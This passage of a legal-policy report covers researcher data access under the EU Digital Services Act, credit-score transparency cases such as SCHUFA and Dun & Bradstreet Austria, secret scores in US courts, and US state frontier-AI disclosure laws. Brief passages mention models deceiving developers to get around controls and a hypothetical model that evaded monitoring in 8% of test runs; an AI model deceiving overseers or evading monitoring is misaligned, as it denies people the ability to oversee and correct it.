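Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe a refused application in *If at first you don’t succeed*. On the day the portal opened, their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities applied for TikTok data about Romania's 2024 presidential election, including reported posts and the platform's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, rejected the application 114 days later because it failed five of the seven conditions.

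The team hadn't even proved that its members worked at their universities, because the documents weren't in a language the Irish regulator accepts. It also hadn't said enough about its commercial independence, its security, its need for the data or what it would publish. Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves, though they point out that they applied before regulators had published much of their guidance. They now regard an application as a legal procedure that needs the university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

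Later applicants can avoid those mistakes, so their applications should fare better. But two members of that team had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, which suggests that a small nonprofit or a lone professor would struggle. Ireland is also a bottleneck, because its regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, was responsible for 15 of the 25 services then designated, according to its *Researcher survey report* (2025).

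### The separate right to public data

Article 40(12) gives researchers a right to data that is "publicly accessible" in a platform's online interface, such as public posts. Researchers don't need a university affiliation, and those at nonprofits qualify. They apply directly to the company, without a regulator's approval, and the company must provide the data without undue delay and, where technically possible, in real time. Researchers must be commercially independent, disclose their funding, protect the data and request only what they need. The procedure for trade secret objections doesn't apply to these requests, which makes sense because anyone can see the information.

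The company handles the application, which is a drawback. According to Bruns's Snurblog, X rejected about three quarters of requests, while TikTok approved about three quarters. Some of the counts may not be representative because they come from the DSA40 Data Access Collaboratory's *DSA40 Data Access Tracker*, which relies on researchers to report their own cases. Approval doesn't guarantee useful data. Goanta and Iamnitchi call TikTok's research API "mysteriously incomplete and buggy".

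In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Years On* lists three violations: the deceptive design of the blue checkmark, an opaque database of ads, and the failure to give researchers public data. On the last point, the Commission objected that X's terms prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, including by scraping. X challenged the decision in the EU's General Court in February 2026.

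The Commission's position also matters for platforms other than X. In the US, researchers who break a contractual ban on scraping do so at their own risk, whereas in the EU a company can break the law by enforcing the same ban against eligible researchers. But enforcement has been limited. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, counts roughly €870 million in fines under the Act, of which only X's involved researchers.

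Researchers have also sued for access to data themselves. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin nonprofit, sued X for public data about Germany's 2025 federal election. A Berlin court ordered X to provide the data in February 2025, then lifted the order in May for lack of urgency, but it accepted that researchers could bring such claims in Germany. In February 2026, a Berlin appeals court ordered X to give the group access to data about Hungary's election. These cases move faster than applications for internal data, but even a few months' delay can make election data useless.

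### ChatGPT as a search engine

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first AI chatbot to come under these rules. OpenAI had reported an average of about 159 million monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search function. Hajdari reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it responds to prompts partly by searching the web. The list of designated services had not changed again by October 18, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026). Researchers can also request data about AI features inside designated services, such as Google's AI Overviews.

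OpenAI's new duties begin in January 2027. If the loan team applied on January 4, the Irish regulator would have until about late April to decide. If OpenAI objected and mediation took the full time allowed, the dispute could last until late August.

It isn't clear whether loan advice is covered, because the Commission based the designation on search and ChatGPT can assess an application without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the chat function could still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. The Next Web, however, notes that a teenager's dependence on a chatbot is not clearly a search risk. The loan team has a somewhat better case, because discrimination is a recognized systemic risk and the team could include prompts that make ChatGPT look up lending criteria.

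If the regulator accepted that argument, Article 40 would still fit the audit unevenly.

| What the loan team wants | Vetted access | Public-data right |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to 19,600 invented applications | Unlikely | Arguable |
| Logs of real loan conversations | Possible, with strict privacy conditions | No |
| OpenAI's internal bias tests | Possible, perhaps in a secure environment | No |
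| Weights and activations | Doubtful | No |

Researchers who study online platforms mostly examine posts, ads and recommendations that already exist. An audit of an AI model needs new answers, produced by prompting it under controlled conditions. Vetted access to company data is a poor way to get these answers because they don't exist until someone sends the prompts, so a company can object that it doesn't have the data.

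Logs of real conversations can't fully replace that experiment. Suppose the chatbot ignores names and approves 60% of applicants with high incomes and 40% of those with low incomes. If half of one group and 40% of the other have high incomes, the approval rates in the logs will be 50% and 48%. This is the kind of gap the team was looking for, but names didn't cause it. The team could adjust for income only if applicants had told the chatbot what they earn, and the same is true of every other relevant difference between the groups.

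The public-data right might help more, although it was written with posts in mind. The team could argue that ChatGPT's answers are publicly accessible because anyone can get them through its public interface, and that OpenAI therefore can't enforce its ban on automated extraction against eligible researchers. OpenAI could reply that it generates each answer privately for one person. If the team won, it could run its script on the product that real applicants use, which would be more useful to this audit than most internal records.

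Article 40 is harder to apply to a model's internals, such as its weights. According to a summary of Annabell's *Regulating a floating signifier* (2026), neither the article nor the delegated act defines "data", and platforms tend to read the word as meaning aggregated, anonymized datasets. Weights are stored numbers, so they could count as data, but the delegated act's examples concern users, content, prices and tests. A regulator would have to stretch those examples to cover the model itself, which is also the secret that OpenAI has the strongest reason to protect.

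Article 40's threshold of 45 million monthly users also excludes a bank's own loan assistant, even if that assistant influences far more lending decisions than ChatGPT does. A team comparing several chatbots could use Article 40 only for those the Commission had designated, and would have to apply separately for each.

The law's treatment of trade secrets transfers to AI models better than its rules on data do. A company that claims secrecy has to suggest another way to meet the request for data, and a public official decides whether the claim is justified. An equivalent law for AI models would also need to let researchers send their own queries to a fixed version of the model, and require disputes to be settled before the developer replaces that version.

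## Credit scores and other automated scores of people

A credit bureau scores only people it already has files on, so the loan team can't test a credit score with invented applicants, as it can a chatbot. Outsiders who want to examine a credit score therefore rely on the rights of the people scored and on officials who can demand records. Outsiders have learned a lot this way about scores whose formulas stayed secret.

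### What US lenders have to explain

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, a US lender that rejects an application must give the applicant specific reasons or explain how to request them. Regulation B, which contains the Act's detailed rules, doesn't let the lender say only that the applicant's score was too low. The reasons must be factors that the scoring system used. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the official commentary says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

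The commentary also accepts a method for choosing the reasons. Suppose a score is a sum of points for separate factors. For each factor *j*, the lender takes the average points, $\bar p_j$, of applicants who scored at or just above the passing mark, and subtracts the rejected applicant's points, $p_j$:

$$g_j = \bar p_j - p_j$$

The factors with the largest gaps become the reasons. If an applicant earned 20 points for length of credit history (the average is 55) and 40 for outstanding debt (the average is 50), the letter would mention a short credit history and perhaps the debt, but it wouldn't need to include the numbers. The letter could help the applicant spot a mistake, but it couldn't show whether a short history justifies such a large penalty, or whether the penalty falls mostly on one ethnic group.

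The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people see their own files at a credit bureau and dispute errors. They can also get a score and the main factors that lowered it, but not the formula. The Federal Trade Commission used these rights to audit credit reports without needing the formula. In its study, published in 2012, 1,001 people checked their reports with expert help and disputed apparent errors. The corrections moved about 5% of them into a better risk category.

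Banks often buy scoring models from vendors that won't show them the code. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance telling banks to validate these models anyway. Vendors were supposed to provide evidence of how they had designed and tested a model, and the bank was supposed to compare the model's predictions with what its own customers later did. A bank that couldn't see the code would have to rely more on changing the inputs to see how the output changed, and on comparing the model with others. Examiners could then check the bank's work, but the public usually can't because examination reports are confidential.

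### The Federal Reserve's study for Congress

In 2003 Congress ordered a study of how credit scores affect different groups. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) explains that its staff did not audit the industry's models, more because of missing data than because of trade secrets. Federal law generally stops lenders from recording race on applications for anything except mortgages, and the companies that built the models had usually removed names and Social Security numbers from their samples. Recovering that information would have been so complicated that the staff could have audited one or two models at most.

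The researchers built their own credit-scoring model. TransUnion, one of the three national credit bureaus, supplied the records of 301,536 anonymous people as of June 2003 and December 2004. The researchers combined these with demographic data from the Social Security Administration, which nobody had done before on this scale. For the model, they chose 19 of TransUnion's 312 credit characteristics and followed industry practice as closely as they could. The data also included two commercial scores for each person, so the researchers could compare those scores with later defaults without seeing either formula.

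All three scores predicted risk within every major group. Black and Hispanic people had lower scores on average than non-Hispanic white and Asian people, and people under 30 had lower scores than older people. The Federal Reserve also found that Black borrowers fell seriously behind on payments more often than other borrowers with similar scores, while recent immigrants did so less often. In a narrow statistical sense, the scores underestimated risk for Black borrowers and overestimated it for recent immigrants. The researchers had no data on wealth, employment or education, so they couldn't fully explain these differences.

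The researchers also tested whether any credit characteristic was acting as a proxy for race. Suppose, for example, that two racial groups are the same size, and 10% of the first and 20% of the second default. Having a store card has no effect on anyone's risk, but 20% of the first group and 60% of the second have one. In the combined data, 17.5% of cardholders default, compared with 13.3% of everyone else, so a model would wrongly give cardholders lower scores. If the researchers rebuild the model using only one group, the penalty disappears because cardholders and others in that group default at the same rate.

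When the Federal Reserve's staff rebuilt their model with data from a single racial group, the scores barely changed. The scores did change when the staff used data from a single age group, and they traced the effect to the length of a person's credit history. The length of credit history was partly a proxy for age, but it also predicted default independently of age, so dropping it would have made the score less accurate.

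The result is good evidence about how companies typically build scores from credit records. It can't clear any particular lender's model, especially one that also uses income or job history. The study is still the best US precedent for an AI audit by a public body, because it shows that investigators may need another government agency's data more than the formula.

### Disparate impact after 2025

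US regulators have since become less willing to act on a difference between groups. A lending practice has a disparate impact if it is neutral on its face but disadvantages a protected group. For decades, Regulation B recognized this as possible discrimination, even without proof that the lender intended it.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop prioritizing disparate impact cases. That November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, proposed removing disparate impact from the regulation. It adopted the change on April 22, 2026, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed it, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The rule took effect on July 21. As KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains, the CFPB now reads the Equal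 Credit Opportunity Act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits as not referring to the effects of an action.

Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that courts may disagree with the rule. The rule also does not change other laws. In 2015 the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and some states have their own lending laws.

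If a lender used the loan team's chatbot, the name gap might still be illegal. Treating two otherwise identical applications differently because one has a name typical of an ethnic group looks like unequal treatment, which the Act still forbids. The lender could respond that it never intended the chatbot to react to names. A model that never saw names but penalized short credit histories would be much harder to challenge under the new rule. Lenders also have less reason to look for such effects, which makes outside audits more important even though their findings carry less legal weight.

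The three major changes that Husch Blackwell lists don't include the duty to give reasons. A rejected applicant is still entitled to them.

### SCHUFA's formula, from secret to published

Germany's main credit bureau, SCHUFA, says it holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the entire adult population. One of them sued after a lender initially refused her a car loan because of wrong information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA had already shown her the data behind her score, but she also wanted to know how it weighted the data and which groups it compared her with.

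On January 28, 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled against her. The court held that lawmakers had meant to protect the score formula as a trade secret, according to *Weltverbrauchertag 2014* (2014), a press release in which Baden-Württemberg's data protection commissioner called for a change in the law. Like a rejected US applicant, a German consumer could check the inputs but not the calculation.

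In 2018 two nonprofits, AlgorithmWatch and the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany, tried to study SCHUFA's formula from outside. Their project, OpenSCHUFA, asked people to upload photos or scans of their SCHUFA reports and add details such as age, gender, income and postcode, and more than 3,000 did. Data journalists from Spiegel Online and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk analyzed about 2,000 of the reports, according to AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box*. They found that SCHUFA was still supplying older versions of its score, so a person could get a worse score simply because their bank had asked for an older version. The Open Knowledge Foundation considered this a source of bias.

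SCHUFA objected that publishing the formula would help dishonest people manipulate their scores. A simpler objection is that the project relied on volunteers to donate reports. Suppose 10% of people in both eastern and western Germany have a poor score, and westerners with poor scores are three times as likely to donate as other westerners, while easterners all donate at the same rate. Then 25% of the western reports will show a poor score, compared with 10% of the eastern ones, entirely because of who chose to take part. *MA Social bias in scoring*, a thesis that used the data, found no strong evidence of bias between east and west. That is mildly reassuring, but self-selection could just as easily have hidden a real gap.

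A larger project is under way in Austria. noyb's *Over 40,000 CRIF queries* describes the privacy group's plan to compare more than 28,000 scores from the credit bureau CRIF with people's real finances. This is a better test because it checks the scores against independent information, but it still depends on volunteers.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people special rights over significant decisions made solely by automated means. SCHUFA could say that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions, while the banks couldn't explain a formula they had never seen. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) changed the law on December 7, 2023, in a case about SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the score is decisive for what a lender or other third party does, according to a summary by the law firm Heuking (2026).

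German courts have disagreed about when a score is decisive. In March 2025 the regional court in Bamberg found that SCHUFA's score was decisive, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*. Other courts have dismissed similar claims and accepted the trade secret defense. In November 2025 an administrative court in Wiesbaden held that SCHUFA had to explain the specific factors and weights behind one consumer's score of 85.96%, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

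By then SCHUFA was preparing to publish its method. On March 17, 2026, it launched a new consumer score that people can calculate themselves, according to *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026). The score runs from 100 to 999 and adds up points for 12 criteria, which SCHUFA selected from about 250 (BIIA, 2025). Consumers and companies now see the same score. Previously, the basic score that consumers received was not the one SCHUFA showed to businesses. SCHUFA calls the new score the first completely transparent one in the world.

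People who can calculate their score from a published formula still can't tell whether the points are justified. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, Germany's federation of consumer organizations, describes complaints from March to May 2026. One man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts scored 695 and felt that this harmed him. Others complained of losing points for moving house or switching to a cheaper provider. The report warns that these cases are not representative, and an unwelcome score isn't necessarily wrong. To check whether the points are justified, an auditor would need records of who later failed to pay, like those the Federal Reserve's staff had.

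Some people told vzbv that they now felt pressure to plan their contracts around their score. SCHUFA's earlier concern that people would manipulate their scores was therefore partly right, although keeping an old phone contract to protect a score is not fraud.

A new German law on scoring, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, applies from November 2026. The law, published in the official gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), bans the use of a person's name, age, sex, address data, social network data and bank account transactions in calculating scores. On request, a company that calculates scores must disclose the personal data and criteria it used, the weights of the most influential ones and who received the score. The company must keep that information for a year.

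So a German score is not allowed to use the trait that the loan team tests. The ban on using age will be harder to apply, because other inputs can partly stand in for it. One complaint to vzbv concerns points for the age of a person's oldest credit card, and the Federal Reserve found that a similar measure partly stood in for the person's age. Banning age as an input doesn't remove that effect.

### Who gets to see the secret

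The 2023 judgment left open what a company must disclose if it claims a trade secret. The CJEU answered that question in a dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract. An Austrian mobile operator had refused the contract to a woman identified as CK because an automated assessment by the company now named Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her not creditworthy.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more than it already had, and lost in October 2019. The judges found that CK couldn't understand her score from being told that the company had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting."

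The company provided nothing further, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK sued again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who said that CK needed her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. So that CK could check these, the expert also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The information CK had already received gave good reason for suspicion, because it showed very good credit, the opposite of what the operator had relied on.

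On February 27, 2025, the CJEU confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The court suggested that telling a person how far different data would have changed the result could be sufficient. For example, CK might learn that she would have got the contract if she had lived at her address for two more years.

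If the company believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. They must do this case by case, so the CJEU rejected an Austrian provision that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. The definition of a trade secret comes from the same EU directive that protects reverse engineering.

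This is a sensible way to divide the information. CK needs reasons she can challenge, and an official with the formula can check that those reasons are the real ones. The staff of data protection authorities have a duty of professional secrecy, and courts can restrict who sees a document. But the official has to understand the material. The Vienna court needed an expert even for a credit score, and a large language model would be far harder to check. Enforcement was also slow. CK won an enforceable ruling in 2019 and was still waiting for her explanation more than five years later.

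Explanations can also give away a formula a little at a time. Take a secret score built like SCHUFA's new one, where *b* is a base value and $p_j$ is the number of points for a person's data $x_j$ on criterion *j*:

$$S = b + \sum_{j=1}^{12} p_j(x_j)$$

If each of the 12 criteria has five levels, and the lowest level counts as zero, the formula has 1 + 12 × 4 = 49 unknown numbers. Anyone who collected the exact data and scores of 49 suitably different people could work out the formula. A bureau therefore has some reason to fear that people will pool their explanations. Lenders could reduce the risk by describing changes in words or giving ranges, but more helpful explanations will always reveal more of the formula.

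### Scores used by courts and schools

When a government uses a secret score, the person it affects can also rely on constitutional rights. US courts have disagreed about how much those rights require.

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison had seen his results from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Its maker, Northpointe, kept secret how it weighted the inputs. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check the inputs because they came from public records and his own answers. But it ruled that a score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that reports containing one must include a warning to judges about the secrecy and about possible bias against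 minorities.

A judge who is warned to be careful still has no way to find out whether a particular score is wrong. At about the same time, journalists at ProPublica showed that outsiders could learn a lot about the scores without the formula. They obtained the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people in a Florida county through a public records request and looked up who was arrested again. Among Black defendants with no new arrest within two years, 45% had a medium or high risk score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Northpointe replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of a new arrest for both groups. Both claims can be true if the groups have different arrest rates, and both sides could make their case using only the scores and arrest records.

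Teachers needed more than the inputs to check their scores in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston ISD* (2017). The Houston school district used scores based on students' test results to decide which teachers to dismiss. The software company SAS calculated the scores with a secret method, and the district didn't verify the company's work. The district admitted that bad data or faulty code could cause errors. It also said that correcting one teacher's score would mean rerunning the analysis for everyone, which could change other teachers' scores. A federal judge in Texas found that teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were right, and let their due process claim go to trial.

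The judge wrote that if a secret score can't satisfy due process, the remedy is to stop using it for such decisions and leave the trade secret alone. He did not order SAS to publish anything. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't independently verify. This remedy suits a government customer well. The vendor keeps its secret but may lose the sale, so it has a commercial reason to allow more scrutiny.

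A prosecutor who has already built a case on a secret program can't easily switch to another. New Jersey prosecutors charged Corey Pickett with murder, relying partly on TrueAllele, a program that calculates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a suspect. Its maker, Cybergenetics, offered to let his experts read the source code under strict conditions, including taking only handwritten notes and accepting heavy financial liability for a leak. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), an appeals court ruled that the defense needed proper access to test whether the program was reliable enough to use in court. It required disclosure of the code under a protective order, which forbids the experts to use or share it for any other purpose.

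The law professor Rebecca Wexler had gone further in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets*, a 2018 article in the Stanford Law Review. She wants courts to abolish the trade secret privilege in criminal cases. The privilege lets the owner of a secret withhold it as evidence. Judges can already refuse requests that are irrelevant or too burdensome, so the privilege only makes a difference when the defendant has shown a need for the evidence. Trade secret law mainly protects companies from competitors, and a criminal defendant is not a competitor. Courts can guard against leaks with a protective order, as they do when businesses sue each other.

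Vendors reply that a protective order can't undo a leak, and that an expert who works for the defense in one case may advise a competitor in the next. They also say that companies will invest less in forensic software if they have to reveal their code at every trial. Their strongest argument is that testing software on samples with known answers is a better way to measure its reliability than reading its code. Cybergenetics made this argument about TrueAllele, saying that the program had about 170,000 lines, which would take eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour.

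Tests are the best way to measure how often a program is wrong, but they can miss an error that affects only unusual samples, and a defendant's sample may be unusual. After a federal judge ordered access to the code of a DNA program written for New York City's crime lab, a defense expert found that the program discarded some of the data in a step the published description of the method didn't mention. Wexler has the better argument when a person's liberty is at stake. Her argument is weaker for a civil audit, where the auditor may well be someone the developer's rivals could hire.

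### When a chatbot only gives advice

All of these people could demand an explanation because a score had affected a decision about them. The loan team's 19,600 applicants are fictional, so none of them can demand one. A real person who asks a public chatbot whether they are likely to get a loan has received advice, but no lender has rejected them. The developer isn't their creditor under US law, and under the GDPR they would struggle to identify a decision with significant effects.

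Different rules apply if a bank sends its credit applications to the chatbot and follows the answers. In the US, the bank would have to give rejected applicants its principal reasons. In Germany, the 2026 law gives consumer borrowers a right to human review and a clear explanation from the lender if its credit check is automated, according to the Bundesgesetzblatt. The 2023 judgment might also allow a claim against the developer, but the bank is the more obvious target because it chose to use the model for lending.

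Models' explanations of their own decisions are unreliable, so the bank should do more than ask the chatbot for its reasons. It could follow the CJEU's suggestion and resubmit the application with one detail changed. Because the chatbot may answer differently each time, the bank would have to run both versions many times. By the sample-size formula used earlier, it would need 167 runs of each to reliably detect that a higher income raised the chance of approval from 50% to 65%. The bank can do this with black-box access, so the developer doesn't have to reveal any trade secrets.

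The loan team could learn very little about the name gap from even an accurate explanation for one applicant. It could ask the bank's real customers to donate their results, but to detect a two-point difference it would need more than six times as many people as OpenSCHUFA attracted. It also couldn't control who volunteered.

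## Laws that require AI developers to disclose or be audited

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that makes the largest AI developers publish safety information. All three let developers remove trade secrets before publishing, and only Illinois requires an independent audit.

The laws wouldn't reveal the name gap in the loan team's chatbot, because they deal with catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers must report deception only when a model deceives its developer outside a test, to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. But a legislature that wanted disclosures about bias might well copy how these laws handle trade secrets.

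Publishing a trade secret destroys it, but disclosing it in confidence to a regulator or auditor leaves most of its value intact.

### The three state laws

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these large developers must publish a framework describing how they test for and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part.

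New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on March 27, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments aligned the act with California's law. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, is slightly more demanding than California's because it requires developers to describe their practices "in detail".

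Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which OpenAI and Anthropic both supported, according to the Daily Herald. The other two states have no equivalent to the act's annual audit, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
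|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties start in 2028 |
| The public sees | Redacted framework and summaries of risk assessments | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report |
| The state also sees | Incident reports, and summaries of the risks from models used inside the company | The same | The same |
| An auditor sees | No audit required | No audit required | Unredacted documents and other necessary materials |
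| Procedure for contesting a redaction | None | None | None |

All three laws have almost the same rule on redactions. A developer may remove what is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. It must also keep the original for five years.

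None of the laws requires the developer to show that original to the state. The only documents regulators get in confidence are incident reports and summaries of internal risks, which are exempt from public records requests. The developer writes the summaries, which are normally due every three months, so an official who reads one can't tell what the developer left out.

The version of New York's RAISE Act signed in December required developers to send a redacted protocol to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The amended Act requires developers to publish their framework but not to send it to anyone. The new AI office in the Department of Financial Services could restore that duty, because it may consider extra reporting requirements, including having frameworks sent to it, under the text in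 Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*. The final law also omits the third-party audit and the whistleblower protections found in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

None of the three laws lets readers sue a developer they suspect of redacting too much, but the attorney general can sue on the theory that a document with unnecessary redactions doesn't comply. In New York and Illinois, the penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest developers that the main duties cover, those with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue.

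The attorney general would also have to suspect a violation before seeing the redacted text, and an employee could supply the reason for suspicion. Illinois forbids developers from punishing safety staff who tell the attorney general about a violation of the Act, and an unjustified redaction would be a violation. The Illinois rule goes further than the federal trade secret immunity described earlier, which doesn't protect anyone's job.

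### What the Illinois auditor may see

Under the White House accord, developers volunteered to work with outside auditors. Illinois will require large developers to hire one every year starting January 1, 2028. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the results.

The auditor gets access to everything "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises, keep the material confidential, and make no copies or notes. Cybergenetics offered similar terms to the defense in the New Jersey murder case for reading its DNA software, though it allowed handwritten notes. An auditor who can't take any data away can still compare a policy with a log, but would struggle to run a new statistical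 analysis.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework not to release a model that evades its monitoring in more than 5% of test runs. The developer redacts the 5% figure, arguing that it would help people defeat the monitoring. The auditor, who can read the redacted figure, checks the test records and finds that the developer released the model after it had evaded monitoring in 8% of runs. This is a material deviation from the framework, so the auditor has to describe it in the report.

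The developer then has 30 days to publish the report "with appropriate redactions" and send the redacted copy to the state. It could remove both percentages. It would have trouble removing the finding that it broke its own rule, because a rival can't use that information to build anything. The public would learn that the developer broke a rule, but perhaps not which rule or how badly.

Illinois officials can ask for access to the report, but under the Act they get it "with redactions", so they would learn no more than the public. A private auditor will therefore see more than the attorney general, unless the attorney general obtains the original another way, such as through a lawsuit.

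The developer also has to explain what it redacts from the report. This partly matches Apollo's contract with OpenAI, under which the evaluator explains how redactions affected its conclusions. In Illinois, however, the developer writes the explanation, and a confidentiality clause could stop the auditor from disputing it.

The audit covers compliance with the Act's framework and disclosure rules. It isn't a behavior audit in the sense used here, because the auditor may never need to prompt the model. The auditor can check that the developer ran the tests it promised in its framework and acted on the results, but a dangerous model can pass if those tests are weak. A bias audit under a similar law would have the same problem, since a developer that had promised only to "consider fairness" would almost certainly comply.

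### Hattingh's criticism of the draft bills

A few weeks before California enacted SB 53, Julius Hattingh, a doctoral candidate at Yale Law School, criticized the drafts of these laws and a Michigan draft in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (2025). He accepted that developers have valuable secrets but objected that the drafts always put secrecy first, even when the public needed the information to understand a serious danger.

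A legitimate redaction can leave readers unable to judge whether a safety test works. For example, if a competitor could copy a new and efficient test as soon as it knew the basic idea, the developer might lawfully remove the test's entire description. Developers can also claim too much as trade secrets, because the definition is broad and nobody tests the claim unless it reaches a court.

He proposed that developers lose the right to redact a trade secret if the public needs it to be reasonably informed about a catastrophic risk or how the developer manages that risk. They could still redact for other reasons, such as national security. Developers would also have to submit their redactions to the attorney general, who could challenge them after letting the company respond and suggest another way to inform the public. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already let the government challenge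 secrecy claims and let members of the public petition it to do so.

The enacted laws include neither change. The New York and Illinois laws give officials less access than the drafts he criticized, which would have let the attorney general ask for the unredacted protocol.

The final Illinois law partly addresses his doubt that private auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to judge trade secret claims. It requires auditors to have technical competence and limits their conflicts of interest. Because the audit covers the whole section that contains the redaction rule, the auditor should also check whether each redaction was necessary. But his doubt about expertise remains, because experience in testing AI models doesn't qualify anyone to decide whether a test procedure has independent economic value.

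Hattingh also warned that generous exemptions could make stricter laws unconstitutional later, because companies would come to expect secrecy. That argument depends on how US courts treat trade secrets as property.

### When forced publication takes private property

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data on its pesticides, and a 1978 amendment to the federal pesticide law let the agency publish such data. The Court held that whether publication would be a taking depended on whether the law guaranteed confidentiality when Monsanto submitted the data.

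| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Would publication be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | No explicit promise of secrecy | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | Secrecy for data marked as a trade secret | Yes, if it destroyed the data's value |
| After September 30, 1978 | No secrecy for health and safety data | No |

Two identical toxicity studies could therefore get opposite treatment if Monsanto had filed one in 1977 and the other in 1979. The legal test is whether the company had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy. The Court set aside an order that had blocked the law, although Hattingh writes that the Court struck down part of the law. Monsanto could ask for compensation after publication, so it wasn't entitled to stop the agency.

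In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, gave companies more protection. Massachusetts had passed a law requiring tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand, and the state planned to publish the lists where this could reduce risks to public health. The court struck down the law. Nobody had promised the companies secrecy, but Hattingh explains that the court found they could reasonably expect it because American law had traditionally let them keep their ingredients secret.

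*Monsanto* and *Reilly* are hard to reconcile on whether a company can expect secrecy when the law doesn't promise it. Monsanto submitted its oldest data without a promise of confidentiality, and the Supreme Court refused to protect that data, partly because the government had long regulated pesticides. *Reilly* protected cigarette makers even though cigarettes are dangerous too, so an AI developer could cite it with some force. But the decision doesn't bind courts outside the First Circuit, and AI developers lack the cigarette makers' century-old tradition of secrecy.

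Hattingh's worry about future laws seems right but limited. A developer that submits an internal risk summary in 2027, under a statute that exempts it from public records requests, has a promise of confidentiality much like the one Monsanto had from 1972 to 1978. If the state published that summary in 2030, it might owe compensation, but it could still change the rule for summaries submitted after that, as Congress did for pesticides. The bigger risk is that a court follows *Reilly* and treats years of permitted redactions as a tradition.

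Requiring confidential inspection is also much easier to defend under takings law than requiring publication. An Illinois auditor who reads a trade secret on the developer's premises, under a duty not to repeat it, doesn't destroy the secrecy that makes it valuable.

### xAI's challenge to California's training data law

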